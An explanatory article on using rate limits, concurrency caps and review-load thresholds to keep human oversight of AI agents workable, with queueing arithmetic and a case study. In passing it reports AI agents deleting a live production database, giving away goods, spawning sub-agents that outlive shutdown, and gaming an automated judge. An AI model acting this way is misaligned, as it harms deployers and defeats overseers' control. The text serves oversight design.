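# Rate limits and speed caps on AI agents as a means of human oversight

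## What speed caps are and why they are proposed for AI agents

A speed cap limits how fast or how often an AI agent may act. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and reads the result, with limited human direction. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers' questions and process insurance claims. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an agent to work and is responsible for it. Agents act faster than the people responsible for them can read and decide, so a fault can repeat hundreds of times before anyone sees it. Slowing the agent down is one proposed remedy.

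People use agents partly to avoid having to supervise them closely. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) include "limited or intermittent human oversight" in their definition of an agent. They find the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act a poor fit for systems that deployers intend to run largely on their own. Someone who sets a speed cap accepts that nobody will watch every action and tries to limit how many go unwatched.

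### Kinds of cap, and what a cap is not

A rate limit caps the number of requests or actions per unit of time, for example 60 file edits an hour. A velocity cap limits how many payments an agent makes, how much it spends, or both. An agent that buys supplies might be limited to ten payments and $500 a day. A concurrency cap limits how many agents or tasks may run at the same time. A minimum interval sets the shortest time allowed between actions.

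Rate limits and minimum intervals have different effects even when their numbers look alike. A limit of 60 edits an hour lets an agent make all 60 in the first ten seconds, so a person who checks after a minute may find them already made. A minimum interval of one minute allows about the same hourly total but spreads the edits out. The token bucket, a common algorithm for rate limits, lets the designer choose how large a burst to allow. A limit on each agent also achieves little if the agent can start more agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, notes that commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Its suggested controls include ceilings on simultaneous sub-agents and on the rate of calls to other software, in case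 a sub-agent keeps running after someone has shut down the agent that started it.

Three other things are easy to confuse with a speed cap:

- An approval step holds a particular action until a person says yes, however slowly the agent works. A speed cap lets actions through without asking anyone, as long as there are not too many of them.
- A stop button ends the activity, but somebody has to press it, and must first have a reason to. A cap takes effect before anyone knows that something is wrong.
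- Proposals to slow AI development concern how quickly companies train and release more capable models. A speed cap applies to a system already in use, and a person can favour either without the other.

A speed cap helps only if people have the authority to intervene. Without it, slowing the agent only delays the damage. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be authorized to stop an agent, pause its workflow, revoke its access to tools or roll back its actions, because otherwise they can approve but cannot really intervene.

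### Server limits and oversight limits

Most existing limits on software protect servers and budgets. Online services restrict requests so that one customer cannot overload the machines, and firms restrict their own usage to control their bills. These limits are based on server capacity or budget, without regard to how fast a person can read. If a service allows 1,000 requests a second because its servers can handle that many, an agent working at half that rate could still make 30,000 changes in a minute. A deployer therefore needs more than a rate limit to show that anyone can oversee the agent.

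A limit meant for oversight can use the same code as a server limit, but its value must be based on how long people take to notice a fault, how long they take to act on it, and how many cases a reviewer can examine properly in a given time (reviewer capacity). That value will often be hundreds or thousands of times lower than the server limit.

### Exposure

The basic relation is short:

exposure = rate × time to notice and stop

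Exposure means the number of actions an agent can complete before a person notices a fault and stops it. If a fault goes unnoticed for 10 minutes, an agent that makes 5 changes a second will make 3,000 changes in that time, while an agent that makes one change a minute will make 10. The rates of several agents add up, so 20 agents making one change a minute each would make 200 changes in the same period. A concurrency cap reduces this total by limiting how many agents can run at once.

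The deployer can reduce exposure by slowing the agent or by shortening the time it takes to notice a fault and stop the agent. Better alarms may be enough for slow agents, but not for fast ones. To bring exposure down to 10 changes while the agent still makes 5 a second, somebody would have to notice the fault and stop the agent within two seconds. Those two seconds would have to cover the delay before an alarm goes off, escalation to a person, that person's decision and the shutdown. No human process is that fast, which is the arithmetical case for capping the rate.

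The relation between exposure and the number of actions does not account for a single irreversible action that does serious harm, such as when a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live production database. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that produced both gradual and one-off losses. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. That loss grew with every sale, so a cap on sales would have limited it. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, a later version gave away a PlayStation 5, which no cap that permits even one transaction a day would have prevented. Actions that involve another organisation are harder to undo. Reid and colleagues point out that a deployer cannot reverse such a commitment alone and must rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the courts. Such actions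 need an approval step, or an agent that lacks permission to take them.

The formula also assumes that the time to notice a fault does not depend on the agent's rate. This is wrong when people learn of a fault only from its accumulated effects, because slowing the agent then delays the discovery. Suppose an alarm goes off after 500 faulty orders, and a person then needs 10 minutes to respond. At 5 orders a second, the alarm comes after 100 seconds and the agent completes another 3,000 orders during the response, for a total of 3,500. With a cap of one order a minute, the alarm comes after more than eight hours and the total is 510. The cap prevents nearly all of the harm done during the response, but none of the harm done before the alarm.

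### Oversight saturation

The arithmetic so far depends on reviewers recognising a fault when they see it, and high volume makes that less likely too. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping enough visibility over agents' activity that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. They call it oversight saturation when agents act faster and on a larger scale than those people can keep up with. Reviewers may still approve every item, but their approval is then only a formality.

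Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to examine a case properly, and so can handle 20 an hour, but the agents produce 200. Either 180 cases go unread or each one gets 18 seconds. Reid and colleagues describe how people's attention fails under this kind of load. With automation bias, reviewers tend to trust automated output too readily and stop forming their own view of the task, so they miss errors. With decision fatigue, repeated requests for approval wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. Reviewers may then disengage, and over time they may lose the skill that the review required.

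Saturation increases exposure beyond what the simple formula predicts. If a faster agent also makes its reviewers less attentive, they take longer to notice problems, so doubling the agent's speed more than doubles the exposure. Saturation is also hard to see from outside. Reid and colleagues warn that it can set in long before any particular failure slips through, so a clean record over several months is weak evidence that reviewers are keeping up. One remedy they propose is to cap the review load at the most a person can sustain and to slow or pause agents that exceed the cap.

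Reid and colleagues call these mechanisms well studied and cite earlier research, but they give no figure for the pace at which people who supervise AI agents begin to fail. It seems safe to accept that a faster pace makes supervision worse, but deployers would have to measure how much worse in their own workplaces. Slowing agents down also doesn't by itself solve a related problem, which Reid and colleagues treat separately. When several agents work on one task, the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across many records, and a reviewer with more time still has to piece it together.

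### An early precedent: the virus throttle

The idea of limiting a machine's speed to give people time to respond is older than today's AI agents. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson of HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm, observed that computer viruses spread "far faster than human-mediated responses". In a June 2002 talk, *Computer Viruses*, Williamson explained why people responded too late. Someone had to examine each new virus by hand and write a signature, the pattern antivirus software uses to recognise it. The signature then had to reach every machine, and staff had to clean up many of the infected ones manually.

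His remedy, a throttle, limited what an infected machine could do to others but did not remove the infection. A fast-spreading virus tries to reach as many different machines as possible, while an ordinary computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. In a 2003 article for the trade journal Virus Bulletin, Williamson and three co-authors put an ordinary computer's rate of new contacts at about one a second and reported that the worm Nimda made 300 to 400 connections a second. The throttle relied on the difference between these rates.

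*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes the mechanism. The program keeps a list of the five machines most recently contacted and lets any number of connections to them through immediately. A connection to any other machine goes through only if the list has a free place; otherwise it joins a queue. Once a second, the program releases the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others bound for the same machine. If 100 connection requests build up in the queue, the program blocks all further connections. Because the program delays excess connections rather than discarding them, a false alarm usually delays the user by a second or so.

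The stopping times that Virus Bulletin printed for a purpose-built test worm, and the time that Twycross and Williamson give for Nimda, were these:

| Worm | Connection attempts per second | Time until stopped | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106.1 s | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 26.5 s | 25 |
| Test worm | 10 | 11.2 s | 11 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.4 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.9 s | 1 |
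| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a worm attempts *r* connections a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by *r* − 1 a second and reaches 100 after 100/(*r* − 1) seconds. That gives 100 seconds for the slowest test worm and 5.3 for the one at 20 attempts a second, close to what the researchers measured. The slowest worm got the most connections out because the throttle released one a second until detection, and that worm took the longest to detect. The queue also avoided the late-alarm problem described above, because it counted attempts while holding them back.

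A worm that stays below one new connection a second never fills the queue. The researchers admitted this in Virus Bulletin but said other defences could deal with slow threats. Because the throttle ran on the infected machine, they worried more that a virus might switch it off. They were looking into moving the throttle into the network.

They also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines to test how the throttle affected an outbreak. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in about 20 minutes, but with a throttle on every machine it did not spread. Throttles on half the machines barely changed how it spread. With throttles on 12 machines, Virus Bulletin reports that Nimda reached all 16 in about an hour, while Twycross and Williamson report that it had not reached them all after 70 minutes.

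The throttle experiments support using a speed cap to contain a fault until someone arrives, but they offer no evidence on whether a person can follow an agent's work at a reduced pace. The program detected and initially stopped the spread by itself, in a quarter of a second for Nimda, which Twycross and Williamson describe as taking the administrator out of the loop. People came in afterwards to investigate, write the signature and repair the machines. The experiments timed only the program's response.

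The throttle also caused unusually little disruption, because normal use rarely came near the cap. In a two-month trial with three users, about 98% of connections went through without delay, the longest delay was five seconds, and the users noticed nothing. Virus Bulletin lists exceptions, including web crawlers and network scanners, whose legitimate work looks like an infection because they contact many different machines quickly. An AI agent chosen for its speed is more like a web crawler than an office computer, so a cap low enough for people to keep up with will usually slow the work the deployer wanted done.

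## Deciding whether to slow the agent or change the review

A speed cap usually reduces useful work somewhat, so a deployer should compare it with the alternatives. In the earlier example, agents handle 200 cases an hour and each case takes three minutes to review, so every hour of agent work creates ten hours of review. The deployer can slow the agents to 20 cases an hour, hire nine more reviewers, send only the riskiest tenth of the cases to a person, or have software examine the cases and pass on the doubtful ones.

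Hiring more reviewers lets a person check every case without slowing the agents. Reid and colleagues list it as an option when the review load exceeds capacity. The cost rises with output, so doubling the agents' work means doubling the number of reviewers. Hiring works best where cases are independent, as with simple insurance claims. It works less well for software, because each change depends on the rest of the program. If ten reviewers each read a tenth of the code, there may be nobody who understands all of it.

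### The case for slowing coding agents

Zechner (2026), who created Pi, a framework for building agents, argues in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* that programmers' slowness used to protect their software. People and agents both make small mistakes that are harmless on their own, such as duplicating a function or adding a needless layer of code. A person can make only so many in a day, learns from some of them, and cleans up when the code becomes too painful to work with. Agents repeat their mistakes unless someone notices and writes an instruction against them, and a group of agents can add many thousands of lines in a few hours. If nobody reads those lines, the team may discover the mistakes only when a new feature won't fit or a release deletes users' data.

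Zechner thinks that by then the agents can't repair the code either. Before an agent changes something, it has to search for the relevant code, and the larger the codebase, the more it misses. It then rewrites things that already exist, making the codebase larger still. He says that two people with agents can reach in weeks a level of complexity that takes large companies years. He proposes a daily limit on generated code, set by how much the team can review, and would write the overall structure by hand. He would still give agents narrow, non-critical tasks whose results the agents can check, as long as a person has the final say.

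Zechner admits that his evidence, mostly outages, buggy products and stories from other programmers, is anecdotal. But he identifies a kind of harm that the exposure formula misses, because no single mistake is serious enough to justify stopping the agent. Slowing the agents without reading their code would only postpone that harm. Zechner's limit helps because the team generates no more code than it can read.

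Willison (2026), another programmer, agreed with this diagnosis the same day. He wrote that changes a team would once have considered over weeks now arrive within hours, and that "cognitive debt is real". Cognitive debt is the gap between what a system does and what its team understands about it. He was not convinced that writing code by hand was the best remedy, but he agreed that programmers need the discipline to balance speed against careful thought. In a recorded talk, he says that running four agents on four problems leaves him "wiped out" by 11am, even when he doesn't review everything they do. If other programmers share his experience, a concurrency cap may help more than a daily limit on code, because the strain comes from keeping several problems in mind at once.

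Teams can also try to make review quicker. The software site threedots.tech recommends keeping code readable because a reviewer of agent-written code has to reconstruct context that people who write code by hand already know. If more readable work cut the review time in the earlier example from three minutes to two, a reviewer could handle 30 cases an hour instead of 20.

Richardson (2026), in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, complains that most work on the problem takes the agents' rate as given and tries to help people keep up. Richardson, a software architect, compares a coding agent to a car that can do 150 mph, which nobody has to drive at that speed. He thinks the safe speed depends mainly on which part of the program the agent is changing:

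- The core domain, which contains the rules specific to the business, needs a low limit. Adapters, which connect the program to other systems, can usually take a high one.
- Agents can work quickly on code that has few connections to the rest and that fast tests can check. Tightly connected code that is hard to test needs slow work whatever its purpose.
- Well-established patterns allow more speed than novel designs, and common programming tools allow more than obscure ones, because the model has seen more examples of them in training.

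A single feature may involve several of these parts, so Richardson expects teams to change speed as they go. He gives no figures for lines or changes per hour. His example of a limit is a rule that a team member must understand a change before it is merged into the shared code. This is an approval step, but it also prevents code from being merged faster than people can understand it.

A team that follows such a rule loses little by slowing its agents, since code that nobody has understood only waits in a queue. Richardson adds that too many changes can overwhelm the automated system that tests and releases them, so that generating code faster leads to fewer successful releases. Teams that would otherwise release code unread lose more speed, and they have to judge whether the understanding they gain is worth the delay.

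### Review at machine speed

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, would speed up the oversight instead. They consider markets in which agents buy, sell and negotiate with one another, making thousands of decisions in an instant. Real-time human oversight will often be impossible there, and they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse widely attributed to automated trading, as a warning. They want oversight to operate at machine speed in three tiers:

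1. AI overseers watch the market continuously, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider instability.
2. Automated adjudicators examine the flagged cases and can place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while they gather information.
3. Human experts decide the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

The system would also need tamper-proof records of every action and standardized audit trails, so that investigators could find the cause of a failure.

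The best argument for this design is that it can contain harm before a person hears of it, as the virus throttle did with Nimda. It also slows only suspicious activity, while a speed cap slows all activity. The temporary hold is still a way of slowing agents down, but it starts after an alarm. Tomašev and colleagues propose this infrastructure but have not tested it on a working market.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare system in which AI agents review one another's reasoning and pass cases to clinicians based on factors including the assessed risk, the agents' confidence and whether the agents agree. The system often called a clinician even when the agents' confidence was high. When it did so at confidence above 90%, it had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. A system that called clinicians only when confidence was low would therefore have failed to send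 them many high-risk cases.

Automated reviewers may also share the faults of the agents they review. Reid and colleagues warn that a language model acting as a judge can make errors that correlate with those of the system it assesses, or be too agreeable towards it. If developers train an agent on the judge's scores, the agent may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues themselves list invented facts, excessive agreeableness and susceptibility to manipulation among the known flaws of agents, and overseers built on similar models could have the same flaws.

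Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are faulty, and an automated reviewer catches 90 of the faults. A second reviewer with the same success rate would catch nine of the remaining ten if its errors were independent of the first's, but none if it missed the same faults. Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as a fixed spending limit, avoid this problem. Software tests can avoid it too, but Zechner warns that tests written by the agents are as untrustworthy as the code they check.

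People would still have work to do. If the first automated reviewer also flagged 2% of the 9,900 sound actions, it would raise 198 false alarms on top of the 90 correct ones. At three minutes each, the 288 cases would take a person more than 14 hours. Someone would also have to check a sample of the actions the software passed, or nobody would learn about the ten faults it missed. Machine-speed review reduces the human work per action, but the total still grows with the agents' output.

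### Sending only some actions to people

Selective review saves people's attention for actions where their judgement matters. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that too much oversight cancels the benefit of delegating work, and that frequent or rushed approval requests make the review worse. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still review actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, that affect outsiders, or that the agent has low confidence in. Singapore's governance framework for agents similarly calls for approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and lets users set further boundaries. A deployer can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable.

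For programming, *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026) recommends a similar mix of explicit boundaries, mechanical checks and focused human review where speed creates risk.

In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes a "leash" that would require an AI system to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or the firing of an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them on it. Schulman thinks developers could start now, because requiring approval before an assistant spends money or hands over a password would already help prevent fraud.

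Informed approval takes time, so it also limits the agent's rate. If the explanation and quiz took 20 minutes, one person could authorize at most 24 consequential actions in an eight-hour day. Schulman expects pressure to abandon the leash because it slows things down. He is more worried that regulators would extend it to protect jobs. He compares this with New York's subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

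Schulman would have the model restrict its own actions, so the safeguard depends on the model identifying a consequential action and requesting review. *Agent-Native Applications* places predefined checkpoints in the software around the agent, which trigger a review even if the model doesn't request one.

Selective review also misses the accumulated damage that worries Zechner. A duplicated function is low-risk and easy to remove, so a rule applied to one action at a time would let thousands through. *Agent-Native Applications* partly addresses this by also letting the coordinating software request a review when costs build up or a pattern looks unusual. A deployer can instead combine approval for risky actions with a cap on the number of routine ones.

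### Whether reviewers keep their judgement

All of these arrangements assume that the people who receive a case can judge it well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to take over in an emergency.

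People who hand over demanding tasks have fewer chances to gather evidence, weigh alternatives and build knowledge. They also lose track of what the system is doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Poor review may also make the agents worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

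If this is right, slowing the agent gives reviewers more time but does not restore the skill they need to use it. The evidence is only suggestive. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on decades of automation research, recent studies of AI users and developers' own accounts. Some of this work concerns other activities, such as essay writing, where an early study looked at brain connectivity in people who wrote with AI.

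They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a multi-step plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The first reply convincingly explains why the task is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose take time, which a speed cap could provide. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what evidence would change their minds. They could take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Reid and colleagues likewise suggest reserving a share of decisions for people. This offers some support for Zechner's advice to write important code by hand, which Willison doubted.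 Even if writing code by hand is slow, it may keep programmers able to judge what agents write. Employers would also have to stop rewarding reviewers for the volume they approve, or reviewers would use the extra time to approve more.

### Missing faults when little happens

Reviewers can also miss faults because they see too few of them. Psychologists have studied this problem since 1948, when Norman Mackworth began publishing laboratory studies of people watching for brief signals. He found that people detect fewer signals the longer they watch, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

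Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the original finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

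Another experiment, in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, compared people who saw 16 targets in each 110-second block with people who saw two. The first group's miss rate fell from 29% to about 17%. The second group's rose from 40% to as much as 76% by the final block, although two targets per block is too few for a precise figure.

When an agent rarely fails, its reviewer seldom sees a fault, even if a cap slows the agent down. Suppose one case in 200 is faulty and a cap holds the agent to 20 cases an hour. The reviewer will see a fault about once every ten hours, which is less than once in an ordinary working day. The cap gives the reviewer enough time for each case but doesn't change the proportion of faulty cases.

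Experiments on visual search suggest that a slower pace will not solve this by itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. Neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped. Only short bursts with common targets and feedback on whether answers were correct reduced misses, but they also increased false alarms.

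*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports some success from scattering known targets among the ordinary images, again with feedback. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared, so planted faults may mainly teach reviewers to find the kinds the deployer thought to plant.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people who review agents. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the decline in vigilance but only four from real workplaces, with mixed results. In one, radar operators' vigilance declined after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators. The evidence on rare targets is firmer, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies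 that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. But checking whether a refund follows company policy takes reasoning, which is different from spotting a shape in an image.

With that caution, batching looks more promising than a slow, steady stream. An agent could prepare its actions and hold them until a reviewer examines a batch in a session of perhaps 20 minutes, instead of watching for hours. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batches that form a logical unit, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. Selecting risky cases would also make faults less rare among the cases reviewed. If 5 of 1,000 cases are faulty, and a filter picks out 100 cases that include 4 of the faulty ones, the share of faulty cases the reviewer sees rises from 0.5% to 4%, but nobody reviews the fifth. Batching is safe only if the actions wait for the review, because a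 fault could repeat all day if completed actions were reviewed once a day.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on whether the deployer can reverse an action, how much harm one bad action can do, and how valuable speed is.

- If one action can do serious harm that nobody can reverse, a person must approve it or the agent must lack permission to take it.
- If one bad action does little harm but many would do a lot, a speed cap is appropriate, at a rate that reviewers can follow. Where speed is valuable, the deployer can raise the cap by paying for more reviewers or for automated checks that don't share the agent's weaknesses.
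- If people can discard a bad result before it affects anyone, the agent can work at full speed. The limit belongs at the point where somebody uses the result.

Three common tasks differ in these respects as follows:

| Task | Can the deployer reverse it? | Harm from one bad action | Value of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | Yes, until someone uses the draft | Very little | Moderate |
| Sending customer emails | No, though a correction may help | Usually small, but serious if the email makes a costly promise or reveals private data | High for urgent replies, low for bulk mailings |
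| Changing a production database | Sometimes, with a log or a recent backup | Anything from one wrong record to the loss of all the data | Usually low, but high during an outage |

When an agent is drafting, the deployer should let it work at full speed and limit how many drafts go into use. An agent that writes 50 product descriptions in a minute does no harm while the descriptions sit in a folder. If an editor can check only ten a day, the company should publish no more than ten a day. The same applies to code, which an agent can draft quickly as long as the team limits how much it merges into the shared codebase.

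Emails need different treatment depending on their content. An agent can send acknowledgements from approved wording quickly, with an automatic check of the recipient and the text. A person should approve refunds above a set amount, legal statements and anything containing sensitive data. The agent can send other replies under a rate cap. For a mailing to 10,000 customers, the agent could send 50 and wait while someone reads them and looks at the first responses. A mistake in the wording would then reach 50 people instead of 10,000, and few customers would notice the short delay.

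A production database holds the live data a business runs on. An agent can read from it quickly if the data is not confidential and the server can handle the load. It can correct individual records at a capped rate if a log preserves the old values. It should not be able to delete tables or change the database's structure without approval from someone who has seen the change work on a copy and knows that the backup can restore the data. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database was an action of this kind. During an outage, when waiting for approval would prolong the disruption, the deployer can let the agent take a few recovery steps that staff have already tested and approved, such as switching to a standby copy.

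## Working out a rate that reviewers can follow

An agent that answers routine emails or corrects single records can work under a rate cap. The deployer can set a reasonable cap based on how many cases the agents pass to people and how long a person needs to review each one.

The calculation uses three terms from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The arrival rate is the number of cases that reach the reviewers per hour. The service rate is the number of cases one reviewer can finish per hour. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the combined service rate of all the reviewers. At a utilisation of 0.7, the average reviewer is busy for 42 minutes of each hour.

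Suppose 20 agents take 30 actions an hour each and escalate 10% of them. That makes 600 actions and 60 escalations an hour. If a review takes three minutes, one reviewer can finish 20 an hour and three reviewers can finish 60, so their utilisation is 1.

The queue will grow without limit even though the team's capacity matches the average rate of escalations, because escalations don't arrive at even one-minute intervals. Reviewers can't recover the time they spend idle in quiet spells, so when cases pile up in a busy spell, nobody has spare time afterwards to clear them.

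The deployer therefore has to aim lower. A target of 70% allows 42 escalations an hour. Since one action in ten leads to an escalation, the agents can take 420 actions between them, or 21 each:

cap per agent = (target utilisation × reviewers × reviews per hour) ÷ (agents × share escalated)

= (0.7 × 3 × 20) ÷ (20 × 0.1) = 21 actions an hour

A deployer who adds another 20 agents must halve the cap to 10.5 actions an hour or find three more reviewers.

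### How the wait depends on utilisation

The standard model of several reviewers sharing one queue gives the average time a case waits before anyone opens it. In this model cases arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The result is:

mean wait = C ÷ (combined service rate − arrival rate)

C is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. For three reviewers, let *a* be the arrival rate divided by one reviewer's service rate, and *u* the utilisation. Then:

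C = X ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + X), where X = *a*³ ÷ (6 × (1 − *u*))

With 42 escalations an hour, *a* is 2.1 and C is 0.49. The team could handle 18 more escalations an hour than it receives, so the mean wait is 0.49/18 of an hour, or about 1.6 minutes. With 57 escalations an hour, C is 0.91 and the team could handle only three more, so the mean wait is about 18 minutes.

| Utilisation | Escalations per hour | Actions per agent per hour | Mean wait |
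|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 0.5 min |
| 70% | 42 | 21 | 1.6 min |
| 80% | 48 | 24 | 3.2 min |
| 90% | 54 | 27 | 8.2 min |
| 95% | 57 | 28.5 | 18 min |
| 99% | 59.4 | 29.7 | 98 min |
| 100% | 60 | 30 | Grows without limit |

Raising the load from 70% to 95% of reviewers' capacity gets the deployer about a third more work from the agents but makes the wait eleven times as long. This is because reviewers can clear a backlog only with their spare capacity. If ten extra cases arrive at once, a team with room for 18 more an hour clears them in about 33 minutes. A team with room for three more an hour needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, and another burst will probably arrive before it has finished.

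The wait for a reviewer matters more if the agent carries on with other work, because it may repeat the same fault in actions that it doesn't escalate. At 95% utilisation, the agent completes about ten more actions before a reviewer finishes its case, compared with one or two at 70%.

A deployer should decide how long a case can safely wait and read the utilisation from the table, since nothing in the mathematics singles out 70%. The right utilisation also depends on team size, because a large team can absorb a burst more easily. With a single reviewer at 70% utilisation, cases would wait seven minutes on average. Three reviewers with separate queues would do no better, so they should share a queue.

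### When the calculation goes wrong

Escalations from agents often arrive less randomly than the standard model requires. If a supplier changes the format of its invoices, all 20 agents may escalate within the same minute. A common approximation multiplies the standard model's mean wait by the average of two measures of variability, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for review times. Both equal 1 in the standard model. If bursts raise the measure for arrivals to 4, the wait becomes 2.5 times as long, or about 4 minutes at 70% utilisation and 45 minutes at 95%.

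The share of actions that agents escalate may also differ from 10%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. For those systems, the share would be at least 10%. The paper also cites READY, a method for measuring how much human oversight a system needs. Two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability. At those shares, the three reviewers in the example could keep up with only 5.4 or 7.1 actions an hour from each agent.

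A small rise in the share of actions that agents escalate can overload reviewers despite the cap. At 21 actions an hour per agent, the team reaches full capacity when the agents escalate 14.3% of their actions. A deployer who sets the cap on actions and never revisits it is assuming that the agents will keep meeting the same mix of easy and hard cases. It is safer to measure escalations as well and lower the cap when they rise.

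Reviewers also take breaks, attend meetings and fall ill. If each of them reviews for only 45 minutes an hour, the team can handle 45 cases, and 42 escalations would use 93% of that capacity. If one of the three goes home sick, the other two can handle 40 an hour, and the queue grows until somebody lowers the cap. To keep two reviewers at 70% of capacity, the cap has to be 14 actions per agent.

The rate can be less exact if each agent stops and waits after every escalation. Twenty such agents can never have more than 20 open cases between them, and they slow down when the reviewers do. However, the reviewers also know that every minute they take leaves an agent idle.

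The three-minute figure is the least reliable, because reviewers who see a long queue can work faster by looking less carefully. Measured utilisation and waiting times then improve, and the deployer may conclude that the cap could be higher.

### Reviewer capacity thresholds

The cap on review load that Reid and colleagues propose deals with several of these problems. They call it reviewer capacity thresholds, and the deployer sets one for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. It then tracks six measures:

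- the age of the approval queue, meaning how long cases have been waiting
- approvals per hour
- dwell time, the time a reviewer spends on a case
- the escalation rate
- the override rate, or how often reviewers reject what the agent proposed
- the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

Dwell time and the escalation rate show whether the numbers used to set the cap were accurate. Queue age shows whether the cap is working. Only the override rate and the planted errors help reveal whether reviewers are exercising judgement. If approvals per hour rise while dwell time and the number of errors caught fall, the team has probably kept up by reviewing less carefully.

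Each level of risk should have its own limit because cases take different amounts of time to review. At 70% utilisation, a reviewer has 42 minutes of review time an hour, enough for 14 three-minute cases, or for one 15-minute case and nine three-minute cases. A single limit of 14 cases an hour would also allow 14 of the 15-minute cases, which would take three and a half hours to review.

When the load exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues would require the system to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The delay has to slow the agent's own work, because holding back finished cases only moves the queue. In the example, an agent acts every two minutes, and adding 51 seconds before each action would slow it to 21 actions an hour. Pausing low-priority agents frees reviewers for more important cases. Adding reviewers works quickly only if trained people are available.

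The available measurements of reviewers at work suggest that the load they can sustain may be lower than they themselves would guess.

### A company where the review load doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces the results in the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it.

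The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level while the number of human reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

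The number of pull requests the median reviewer commented on stayed at about three a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The reviewers' real capacity may be higher than three a month, because a person can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, particularly if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the problems. The records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

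The waiting times are easier to interpret. He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved version of a change until someone merged or closed it. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all changes together, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed this kind of review. In the formula's terms, the company kept its authors at full speed and sent a smaller share of their work for close human review.

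He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the study's best evidence against slowing anyone down. But the researchers note that these measures miss many defects, outages and the gradual decline of code that is hard to maintain, which is the damage Zechner worries about.

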